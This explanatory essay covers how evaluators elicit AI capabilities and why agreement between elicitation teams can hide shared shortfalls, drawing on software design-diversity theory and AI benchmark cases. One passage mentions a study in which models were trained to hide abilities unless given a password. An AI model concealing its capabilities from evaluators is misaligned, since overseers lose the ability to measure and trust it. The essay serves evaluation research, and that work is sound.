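# Diversifying elicitation teams so that the spread of their scores is informative

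## What the spread of elicitation scores can and cannot show

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to show what it can do. A language model may fail a programming problem when it has to answer in one line, then solve it when it can write out its reasoning, run code and try ten times. A test score therefore reflects the testers' skill as well as the model's ability. This matters most when governments and AI developers test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, because clumsy testing can give a dangerous model the same low score as a harmless one.

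One check is to have several teams elicit the same model on the same tasks and compare their scores. If the scores differ widely, at least some teams failed to elicit all of the model's ability. Close agreement can mean that the teams have found nearly all of it, or that they all fell short for the same reason, as teams with similar software and habits often do. Diversifying the teams by method, tools, expertise and access to the model is an attempt to make the spread of their scores informative.

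### What elicitation involves

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published guidance called *Best Practice* that treats elicitation as an experiment. Evaluators change the prompt, the randomness of the model's output, the amount of reasoning or the number of attempts, and record how each change affects the score. They tune on one set of tasks and report results on another, typically 20–30% of the total, which they leave untouched until the end. This helps prevent overestimation, because a team that tunes on the tasks it reports may end up measuring how well its prompt fits those tasks. Too little elicitation effort leads to underestimation.

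Some elicitation techniques change much more than the wording of a prompt. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists giving the model a command line or internet access, running it inside a program that guides it through repeated steps, and having several copies criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as using five to twenty times more training compute. The software a team puts around the model is the team's toolchain, which much of the literature calls a harness or scaffold.

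The guidance also says that elicitation need only aim for the level of ability relevant to the evaluation's purpose, not the upper bound of the model's ability. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding what three different scores for one model mean together.

### Four terms in a score

The ceiling is the highest score that any available elicitation method could draw from the model within a stated budget of money, time and computation. Headroom is the gap between the best score so far and the ceiling. The spread is the variation of scores between teams, which evaluators can give as a range or a standard deviation. Any one team's result then has four parts:

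**score = ceiling − shared shortfall − team-specific shortfall + noise**

The shared shortfall comes from causes that hold back every team, such as a tool that none of them has or a prompt library they all use. The team-specific shortfall comes from causes that vary between teams, such as a bug in one team's code or a good idea that only one team had. Noise is chance variation between runs, since a model given the same task twice may solve it only once.

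Subtract one team's score from another's and the ceiling and the shared shortfall both cancel:

**score of A − score of B = (specific shortfall of B − specific shortfall of A) + (noise of A − noise of B)**

If noise is independent of the team-specific shortfalls, the variance of the whole group's scores is the variance of those shortfalls plus the variance of the noise. The spread would therefore be the same whether the shortfall shared by all teams was 2 points or 40.

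Leaving noise aside, headroom is the shared shortfall plus whatever specific shortfall the best team still has. The spread of scores gives some evidence about the specific part but none about the shared part. When teams' own mistakes lower their scores by anywhere from 5 to 30 points, the best team would be lucky to have made none. Estimating the best team's specific shortfall from the spread is a statistical problem with its own assumptions.

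### An invented example

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model's ceiling is 80. Of those 80 tasks, 25 require contacting another machine over a network. Three teams test the model with toolchains that have no network connection, and they score 50, 51 and 52. An organiser then keeps the team that scored 51 and replaces the other two with teams whose toolchains can reach a network. The new scores are 51, 63 and 74. The numbers are made up, and the example assumes zero noise for simplicity.

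| Team | Score | Shared shortfall | Team-specific shortfall | Distance from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Similar teams* | | | | |
| A, no network | 50 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| B, no network | 51 | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| C, no network | 52 | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| *Diversified teams* | | | | |
| B, no network | 51 | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| D, network | 63 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| E, network | 74 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Team B did the same thing both times, and its missing network connection lowered its score by 25 points each time. Once other teams had a connection, that loss moved from the shared column to the team-specific one and showed up as a difference in scores. The range grew from 2 points to 23 and the standard deviation from 1 to about 11.5.

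The organiser can observe the scores but not the ceiling. The similar teams' scores of 50, 51 and 52 fit a ceiling of 80 with a shared shortfall of 25 as well as they fit a ceiling of 55 with no shared shortfall. The score of 74 rules out a ceiling of 55, but it does not establish that the ceiling is 80. Diversification exposes only those causes of a shortfall on which the teams differ. Perhaps none of the diversified teams could retrain the model on examples of the tasks, and retraining would have raised the score to 90.

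Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a point about attacks on AI models that carries over to agreement between teams. A procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind is under test, however high its success rate. Say that similar teams would land within two points of each other nine times in ten, whether headroom were large or small. Their agreement then leaves the odds where they were. If diversified teams would agree that closely nine times in ten when headroom is small but only once in ten when it is large, their agreement shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards small headroom. (These rates are also invented.)

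Something close to the network example happened in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests that Palisade Research, a safety research group, opened to AI agents. In the earlier contest, every challenge could run on the contestant's own machine, and Palisade's agent, built on the coding tool Claude Code, solved 19 of 20, matching the top score. A week later, in a contest where about two-thirds of the challenges required contact with external machines, Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2 of 62, while an outside team's agent, CAI, solved 20. Petrov and Volkov attribute their low scores to a toolchain that wasn't designed for external machines. Entrants brought whole agents, so the underlying models could also differ, and the gap can't be attributed to elicitation alone. Still, if Palisade's agents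 had been the only entries, their scores would have looked like consistent evidence that AI was bad at this contest.

### When agreement misled

A case from June 2024 is cleaner because two teams tested the same model. Meta had concluded from CyberSecEval 2, its set of security tests, that language models were unlikely to disrupt the exploitation of software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer-overflow tests, where the model must craft an input that overruns a program's memory. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, first reran Meta's prompt and got 0.02, so the two teams' scores differed by 0.03.

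Both results came from a format in which the model received a source file and had to reply with only the answer, without reasoning. Glazunov and Brand then let it reason at length and gave it a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python. The model scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Rerunning the original method had checked Meta's arithmetic but not the method itself. Even the improved set-up still understated what a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, could do. That model scored only 0.26 with twenty attempts, and adding one sentence that told it to find and exploit a vulnerability raised the score to 0.72.

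The problem persists with stronger models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its standard toolchain discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the company retained the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it. For the later GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard toolchain and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. If ten teams had written different prompts inside the standard toolchain, the model would have lost its reasoning between moves for all of them.

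With the developer's features switched on, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across six levels of reasoning effort. Close agreement does go with little headroom here, but that is because scores can't exceed 100%.

Most cases are harder to interpret. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three coding toolchains on a hard set of tasks and found no detectable difference between any pair when averaging over seven models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three toolchains on 642 programming tasks and found that the choice of toolchain explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. These results are decent evidence that the features on which those toolchains differ matter little on average, but weak evidence that the models could not have scored higher, because neither comparison could detect the effect of a method that all three of its toolchains lacked. The averages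 also hide differences between toolchains for single models, which ranged from −14.4 to +8.9 points in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. These differences matter because an elicitation exercise usually concerns a single model.

Total scores can also hide disagreement between teams. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the toolchain can change which tasks a model solves without raising the total. If two teams each solve 50 of 100 tasks with no overlap, their scores have a spread of zero, yet together they have shown that the model can solve all 100. Organisers therefore need task-by-task results, which also show whether teams tend to miss the same tasks.

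### Raising the best score and estimating what is left

An organiser may want several teams for either of two purposes, and they call for different conduct.

If the aim is the highest possible score, teams should copy whatever works, and money should go to the strongest teams. One team may be enough. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a single team's work on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. The team's starting design, with GPT-4o and ten attempts per task, solved 43 of 85. After the team added tools, planning steps and more turns, the same model solved 79 with five attempts. Such a result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

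Estimating headroom means estimating how far a later team could raise that floor. A team that is unlikely to win is still worth hiring for this if it would fail for different reasons from the favourites. Sharing a good method early makes headroom harder to estimate. If the organiser in the invented example had given all the original teams a network tool on the first day, they would have scored 75, 76 and 77. The best score would have been higher than the diversified teams achieved, but the organiser would again have had close agreement among similar teams and no way to tell whether another shared gap had caused it. An organiser who wants both a high best score and an informative spread can record the teams' separate results before pooling their methods.

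Either aim needs a stated budget, because the ceiling depends on the budget. UK AISI points out that malicious users differ in skill, expertise and computing power, so a lone amateur and a well-funded group will have different headroom with the same model.

To compare models, ARC Prize keeps its standard toolchain, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and now reports labelled scores from both toolchains. A common toolchain makes for a fair ranking, but a flaw in it lowers every model's score, possibly by different amounts.

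### What evaluators have tried so far

Several published evaluations have used parts of this design, but none appears to have combined varied teams, assigned methods, teams that don't know about each other's work, and an analysis of the spread of scores to estimate headroom.

The closest example is a pilot reported in November 2024 by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which issued the July 2026 guidance under a later name. American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. They deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The model scored 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions, 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four worked examples, and 82.7 with the American prompt, which used detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning. The reported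 margins of error were under half a point, so noise explains little of that range.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore at first scored 89.9, while the other two institutes scored 94.8 and 96.4. The institutes compared code and logs and traced the differences to token limits and to how software extracted the final answer. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2. Here the spread did expose a shortfall specific to one team. But the experts met weekly throughout and used the differences to reconcile their methods, and they did not ask how much higher a fourth team might have scored.

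The network's later work moved further from separate attempts. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe a cybersecurity strand in which institutes divided up variations of prompt, tools, temperature (the randomness setting) and token budget, and analysed them in one statistical model. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, even though the models had room to score higher. On InterCode-CTF, a model solved about half the tasks on some attempts but not others, so counting any success would have raised the scores. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each institute's documented role in the network's three published exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models, while others contributed tasks, translations and annotation. The institutes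 mostly shared the work of one evaluation rather than repeating it independently.

Palisade's contests had varied teams and a prize, and the organisers used the results to rank agents and compare them with people. They don't describe assigning methods to teams or trying to infer headroom from the gaps between teams' scores. *Harness-Bench* (2026) comes closest to that analysis, reporting the standard deviation of each model's score across seven toolchains. However, it aims to compare toolchains, and it treats the standard deviation as a measure of how sensitive a model is to the choice of toolchain.

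## Why separate teams miss the same tasks

Software engineers have studied shared failures since the 1970s under the name "design diversity", the practice of building one component in several different ways so that a single design mistake does not disable every version. Its best-known form is N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write separate programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same input, and a voting step selects the majority output. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, list the flight-control software of the Airbus A320 family and several railway signalling systems as examples of design diversity.

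Voting helps most if the programs rarely fail together. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are statistically independent, both fail on one input in a million. Early advocates tended to assume that keeping the teams apart would make their programs' failures independent. A mathematical argument from 1985 shows that it generally won't. The argument also applies to elicitation, with teams in place of programs and tasks in place of inputs, where a failure is a task that the team did not get the model to solve.

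### The Eckhardt–Lee model

The model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) is based on one function, θ(x), the probability that a team drawn at random from some population of teams misses task x. Littlewood and colleagues call this the difficulty function. It depends on the population as well as the task, since a task that requires a network connection is hard for teams without network tools but may be easy for others.

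The derivation has four steps:

1. Draw one team and one task at random. The chance of a miss is the average of θ over the tasks, written E[θ].
2. Now fix a task x and draw two teams independently. Each misses x with probability θ(x), and knowing the first team's result does not change the odds for the second. The chance that both miss x is θ(x)².
3. Draw the task at random as well. The chance that both teams miss it is the average of those squares, E[θ²].
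4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so E[θ²] can be split in two:

**P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)**

The first term, (E[θ])², is the rate at which two teams would miss the same task if their misses were independent. A variance can't be negative, so on average two random teams miss the same task at least that often. The two rates are equal only if every task is equally hard.

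In the model, the teams' misses are therefore independent on each task but dependent across all tasks. The first team's miss is evidence about the second team only when we don't know which task they attempted. In that case, the miss suggests that the task is probably hard, so the second team is more likely to miss it too. This happens even if the teams have no contact. Contact, such as a shared hint, would make them miss more of the same tasks.

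Suppose half the tasks have θ = 0.1 and the other half θ = 0.9. The average is 0.5, so two teams would both miss 25% of the tasks if their misses were independent. They actually both miss (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 41%. When the first team misses a task, there is a 90% chance that it came from the hard half, which raises the second team's chance of missing it from 50% to 82%.

Adding teams also helps less than it would if their misses were independent. The chance that N random teams all miss a task is E[θ^N]. With five teams, that is 29.5% in this example, compared with 3.1% under independence.

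Difficulty varies widely in real tests of AI. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The runs combined many models with many toolchains, and the average run missed 47% of the tasks. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, there would be almost no chance of all 166 runs missing the same task, but 27 tasks were missed by all of them.

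A task that no team solves has θ = 1 in the Eckhardt–Lee model, which doesn't distinguish between three possible reasons: the tested model lacks the ability, the task is broken, or every team in the population lacks the right method. Only the last is a shared shortfall in the sense of the first section, because the other two lie above the ceiling.

Its result is also an average over many possible pairs of teams. Two particular teams may happen to miss quite different tasks. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a coin landing heads twice, which doesn't show that the coin is biased. The formula above also doesn't cover teams that the organiser has deliberately assigned different methods, because those teams come from different populations, each with its own θ.

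### Why common misses narrow the spread

The same function determines how far apart the teams' scores will lie. Let each team attempt the same n tasks once, and let its score be the fraction it solves. On a task with difficulty θ the outcome is a yes or a no, and the variance of such an outcome is θ(1 − θ). If a team's misses on different tasks are independent of one another, the variances add up. Dividing by n² to turn a count into a fraction gives

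**Var(score) = (E[θ] − E[θ²]) / n**

E[θ²] is the share of tasks that two random teams both miss. It has a minus sign in the formula for the spread, so for a fixed average score, the spread narrows as teams miss more of the same tasks. The table shows this for ten tasks and an average score of 50%.

| Difficulty of the tasks | Both teams miss | Second team misses, given that the first did | Standard deviation of a team's score |
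|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 0.158 |
| Half 0.3, half 0.7 | 29% | 58% | 0.145 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 41% | 82% | 0.095 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 50% | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, all the teams miss the same five tasks and score exactly 50%, so the spread is zero. If those five tasks are within the model's ability, the headroom is 50 points.

A task adds most to the spread when half the teams solve it, and nothing when all of them do or none do. The standard deviation also shrinks as the test gets longer. With 100 tasks, the figures in the table fall to about a third of their size, so a two-point gap is larger relative to the standard deviation on a long test than on a short one.

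The formula leaves two things out. First, it does not separate noise from differences between the teams' methods, which takes repeated runs.

The second omission is more serious, because a team's misses on different tasks are often not independent. Suppose ten tasks all require a tool that half the teams lack, and the teams that have it solve everything. Each task has θ = 0.5, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.158. But every team scores either 0 or 1, so the true standard deviation is 0.5. A cause that affects many tasks within one team widens the spread, as the missing network connection did in the first section's invented example. The formula is best read as the spread to expect when teams differ only in small, unrelated ways.

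Different toolchains can produce scores with little spread. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three coding toolchains with two models on 50 tasks and found pass rates within 0–8 percentage points of each other. These gaps are no wider than luck would typically produce, since two toolchains that each solved every task with probability one half, independently of each other, would typically differ by about 10 points. Yet the toolchains behaved differently. There was a 40-fold gap in the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) they used per solved task, and they had characteristic kinds of failure that recurred with both models.

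### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested how often separate teams fail together in practice. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program takes a set of radar points, checks fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the entry test would not filter out mistakes that many versions shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

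The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, gives 127 as the expected number of such cases if the programs had failed independently.

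Programmers a continent apart still produced the same faults. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared had appeared at both universities. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 inputs. Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds. Others had to decide whether three points lie on a line, which they do when the angle is either zero or 180 degrees, and checked only one of the two. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same fault, which is the assumption behind θ. In a questionnaire, the programmers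 gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts they had found hardest.

Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from ambiguity in the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment. Ambiguity was a concern because every programmer worked from the same specification, so one unclear sentence could have misled many of them at once. Students make more mistakes than professionals, which affects how often programs fail but doesn't explain why the failures coincide.

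Voting was still useful despite this result. Littlewood and colleagues report that three-program systems using a majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some were less reliable than some single programs.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which ran 23 models in total. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 configurations. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and most of the other 21 had not produced a usable program. The 48 passing programs then ran on a million random inputs.

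Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. (In 1986, six of 27 never failed. Ron and colleagues say that 24 of the original programs had failures, but the original table shows 21.) At least two of the other 21 programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, far more than the 115 expected if failures were independent.

The ratio of 3.7 understates how much the failures overlap because a single program failed 10,469 times, and its chance collisions with the other programs account for roughly three-quarters of the expected 115. The gap is much larger within each language. At least two programs failed together on 419 inputs in Python, in Rust and in Pascal, against an expected 24, 5 and 3 respectively. The identical counts suggest that one set of inputs makes programs fail in all three languages.

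Inspection of the code suggests that many programs made the same mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14, test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but these programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the circumcircle is much larger than the smallest enclosing circle, so these programs can report that the points don't fit when they do. The error appeared in all three languages and across several agents.

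Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which the text didn't make clear how to measure an angle. It fits the circle error less well, because the condition is clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. The circle error is more worrying for elicitation, since an organiser can rewrite an unclear instruction more easily than remove a shortcut that most teams find natural.

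Majority voting again reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Over half of the single-program average comes from one program with 10,469 failures, which two sound programs can outvote. Voting did much less to correct the shared error. The worst group still failed 419 times, as one would expect when at least two of its three members make the same mistake.

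An elicitation exercise would seldom take a majority vote, because if one team gets the model to break into a test machine, the model can do it, however many other teams failed. But the same pattern applies here, since extra teams are much better at exposing one team's mistake than a mistake most of them make.

Both experiments used one specification, and the 2026 study produced only one program per configuration, so the exact counts would change on a repeat. Failures were also much rarer than misses are in a hard AI evaluation. The experiments support the claim that working separately leaves failures correlated, but they don't give a value of Var(θ) that an organiser could use.

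### Using φ to test whether teams differ

Ron and colleagues also measured how closely each pair of programs failed alike, and organisers can use the same measure on elicitation teams. Write down a 1 for each task a team missed and a 0 for each task it solved. The φ correlation is the ordinary correlation between two teams' lists. If one team misses a fraction a of the tasks, the other misses b, and both miss c, then

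**φ = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b))**

A φ of 1 means the teams missed exactly the same tasks. A φ of 0 means their misses overlapped as much as independence predicts, and a negative φ means they tended to miss different tasks. The two teams in the first section that each solved a different half of 100 tasks have φ = −1, even though their scores are identical.

In the example with difficulties of 0.1 and 0.9, two typical teams have φ = (0.41 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.64. In general, the expected φ for random teams from one population is roughly Var(θ) divided by E[θ](1 − E[θ]), which makes it possible to rewrite the variance of the scores:

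**Var(score) = E[θ](1 − E[θ])(1 − φ) / n**

As φ approaches 1, the spread from small, unrelated differences disappears.

Two teams can have a high φ even if they used different approaches, because both tend to miss the harder tasks. It is therefore more useful to compare φ for pairs of teams meant to be alike with φ for pairs meant to differ. If φ is just as high for the pairs meant to differ, the intended differences have not changed which tasks the teams miss.

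Ron and colleagues made this comparison for coding agents. φ is undefined when either program in a pair never fails, so they could compute it for 210 of the 1,128 pairs.

| | Pairs with a defined φ | φ = 1 | φ zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |
| Different agents | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |

Unrelated failures were nearly three times as common in pairs from different agents as in pairs from the same agent. But more than half of the pairs from different agents still failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages. An organiser who had counted these agents as separate teams would have overestimated how much independent evidence they provided.

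Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. On average, 65.9% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. Eckhardt and Lee would predict some of that excess, because the chance baseline treats all tests of a given type as equally hard.

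They then compared the reliability gain from a majority vote among five programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The vote achieved 24% of that expected gain when all five programs came from one model and 44% when they came from different models. Mixing programming languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts raised it only from 42% to 44%.

This is discouraging for elicitation, because every team tests the same model and so cannot vary the model, the most effective of these three differences. It also suggests that teams that differ only in prompt wording will add little. But the study used plain requests for code, without tools or retraining, and teams that use those may differ much more in which tasks they miss.

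AI agents acting as elicitation teams can run on models other than the one under test, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one collection of test results, Google's *text-unicorn* and *palmyra-x-v3* from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated connection. The paper also finds that more accurate models agree more in their errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways. The first study measured which wrong answer a model chose and the second measured which tests a program failed, so it is unclear whether better models will make teams more or less varied.

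A low φ can also hide a shared mistake. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, the same misunderstanding led to the same fault in two programs' check for points on a line, but it caused 231 failures in one and 37 in the other because the rest of their code differed. All 37 were among the 231, yet φ for these failures alone is 0.4. Nogueira and colleagues found a more extreme case in a problem where 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, most of which came from one flawed approach. Reading the logs of a few shared misses is the only reliable way to catch this. φ is also noisy on small tests. For two unrelated teams, it is typically about 0.1 away from zero with 100 tasks and about 0.3 away with ten.

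Finally, φ compares teams two at a time, while an organiser wants to know how often all of them miss the same task. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations don't determine this, because groups with identical correlations can differ in how often every member fails. In a set of mathematics questions, 5.2% were missed by all 67 models, whereas calculations from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. That 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result still suggests that organisers should directly count the tasks every team missed, rather than estimate the number from φ.

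## Assigning a different method to each team

Teams that choose their own methods often choose similar ones and then fail on similar tasks. An organiser can counter this with what safety engineers call forced diversity, telling one team to improve the prompts, another to build tools and a third to retrain the model.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to cover it.

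### Two methods, two difficulty functions

Let θA(x) be the probability that a team using method A misses task x, and θB(x) the same probability for method B. If an A team and a B team work separately, both miss x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over the tasks gives

**P(A and B both miss) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)**

The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for A are mostly hard for B too, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. If A and B are the same method, the covariance becomes Var(θ) and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. With two different methods, the teams can miss fewer tasks together than they would if their misses were independent.

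In the previous section's example, all teams used one method, A, and missed half the tasks with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9, so two teams missed the same task 41% of the time. Now suppose a second method, B, has these probabilities swapped between the two halves. Each team still misses half the tasks on average, but a team using A and a team using B miss the same task only 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9), compared with 25% under independence.

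Real methods rarely complement each other so well. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data and found that it was positive for the programs from the Knight–Leveson experiment and negative for the second set, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived in their 2001 review.

Different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Expanding (θA − θB)² and rearranging gives

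**E[θAθB] = ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²]) − ½E[(θA − θB)²]**

Here E[θA²] is the share of tasks that two A teams both miss, and E[θB²] is the same share for two B teams. A mixed pair is therefore expected to miss no more tasks together than the average of the two matched pairs, and fewer if any task is harder for one method than for the other.

### Several procedures searching one program

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) presents a later version of the model that is closer to elicitation. In it, several procedures, such as running tests and reading the code, all search one program for faults. Elicitation teams search one AI model for abilities in much the same way. A fault corresponds to a task within the AI model's ability, and a procedure that misses the fault corresponds to a team that can't get the AI model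 to solve the task. One success is enough in both settings, because engineers can fix a fault once any procedure has found it.

Repeating the same procedure brings diminishing returns because successive rounds tend to miss the same faults, just as teams drawn from the same population tend to miss the same tasks.

If two rounds of procedure A would leave the same share of faults as two rounds of procedure B, then one round of each leaves a smaller share. By the identity above, the reduction is half the mean squared difference, E[(θA − θB)²]. With more than two procedures, it is best to use them all and divide the rounds as evenly as possible, so five rounds of three procedures should be split 2–2–1 rather than 3–1–1. If only two of the three can be used, the best pair is the one with the largest mean squared difference.

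These results depend on a condition that Littlewood and colleagues call indifference, which for two procedures means that E[θA²] = E[θB²]. Equal average miss rates are not enough. Suppose A teams miss each task independently with probability 0.5, while B teams all solve the same half of the tasks and always miss the other half. Both methods miss 50% of tasks on average, but the share of tasks missed by both teams in a pair is 25% for two A teams and 50% for two B teams. For a mixed pair it is 25%, no better than for two A teams.

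The rule about even spreading needs a stronger form of the condition, in which swapping the names of the procedures never changes the result. For example, two rounds of A and one of B must leave as many faults as two rounds of B and one of C.

### The railway-signalling experiment

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with data from an earlier experiment. Researchers taught 88 computer-science students the principles of railway signalling, then trained half of them to check code by reading it and half to test how the program behaved. The students searched two simulated signalling programs for faults. Each contained eight planted faults, modelled on ones the researchers had seen at signalling contractors. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

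The share of checkers who missed a fault estimates θA for that fault, and the share of testers who missed it estimates θB. The table shows the average share of faults that one person, or both members of a pair, would miss.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
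| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In Program 2, the faults that were hard for checkers tended to be easier for testers, and the mixed pair did better than independence would predict. In Program 1, the correlation was slightly positive. The mixed pair still did better than two checkers, but by 3.6 percentage points instead of 7.4. Checkers were better than testers in both programs, so indifference did not hold in either. Indifference guarantees an advantage for mixing, but these results show that it isn't necessary for one.

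The methods differed more than their average scores suggest. In Program 2, checkers and testers were only five points apart on average, yet 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. The closer the methods are to indifference, the closer the teams' totals tend to be, even if the teams solve quite different tasks. Task-by-task results therefore matter most when the methods are evenly matched.

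Much of the difference came from one type of fault. Four of the sixteen faults involved labels that encode the routes trains may take over sections of track. Checkers missed 70% of these and testers missed 29%, while checkers missed 33% of the other twelve faults and testers missed 55%. Within each type, the covariance was almost zero. The averages for the two types alone therefore predict that a mixed pair would miss 18.8% of all the faults, close to the 18.9% calculated from the fault-by-fault data. Elicitation organisers could also sort tasks in advance, perhaps by whether they need specialist knowledge or a long series of actions, and compare methods within each type.

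The evidence is limited to students, simulated programs and sixteen faults. Unlike elicitation organisers, the experimenters knew how many faults there were to find, because they had planted them. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) did something similar with AI. It trained language models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the abilities without the password. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. An organiser could try out methods on such a model first, but a deliberately hidden ability may respond to different methods from one that testers have merely failed to draw out.

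### When one method is much better

Negative covariance does not guarantee that mixing is best. Suppose A teams miss half the tasks with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.3, while B teams miss the same halves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. The covariance is negative, because A does relatively badly where B does relatively well. But on average a pair of A teams will both miss 5% of tasks, while a mixed pair will both miss 12%, because B is much weaker overall.

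The identity shows where the balance lies. If A is the better method, mixing beats two A teams only when

**E[(θA − θB)²] > E[θB²] − E[θA²]**

In words, the methods must differ from task to task by more than B's overall disadvantage.

Littlewood and colleagues give their own example in which mixing methods does not help, but only because they treat all faults of one type as equally hard to find, which makes repeating a method look better than it is. They imagine a new railway program in which half the faults involve route labels, and calculate that two testers would miss 19.2% of faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. Reweighting the data for individual faults in the same way gives about 23% for two testers and 19.5% for the mixed pair.

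The best pair of methods may also leave out the best single method. The 2001 review describes a case in which A and B are the two strongest methods, yet weaker methods C and D make a better pair because they differ more. It adds that developers seldom know the strengths of their methods well enough to make such choices in advance.

Experiments haven't produced a simple rule either. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (Popov, Stankovic and Strigini, 2012) used a large collection of programs to study the effect of requiring particular differences between paired programs. Some combinations of requirements worked much better than leaving diversity to chance. But the gains varied widely between requirements and between programming problems, and more diversity was not always better.

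### Choosing the methods

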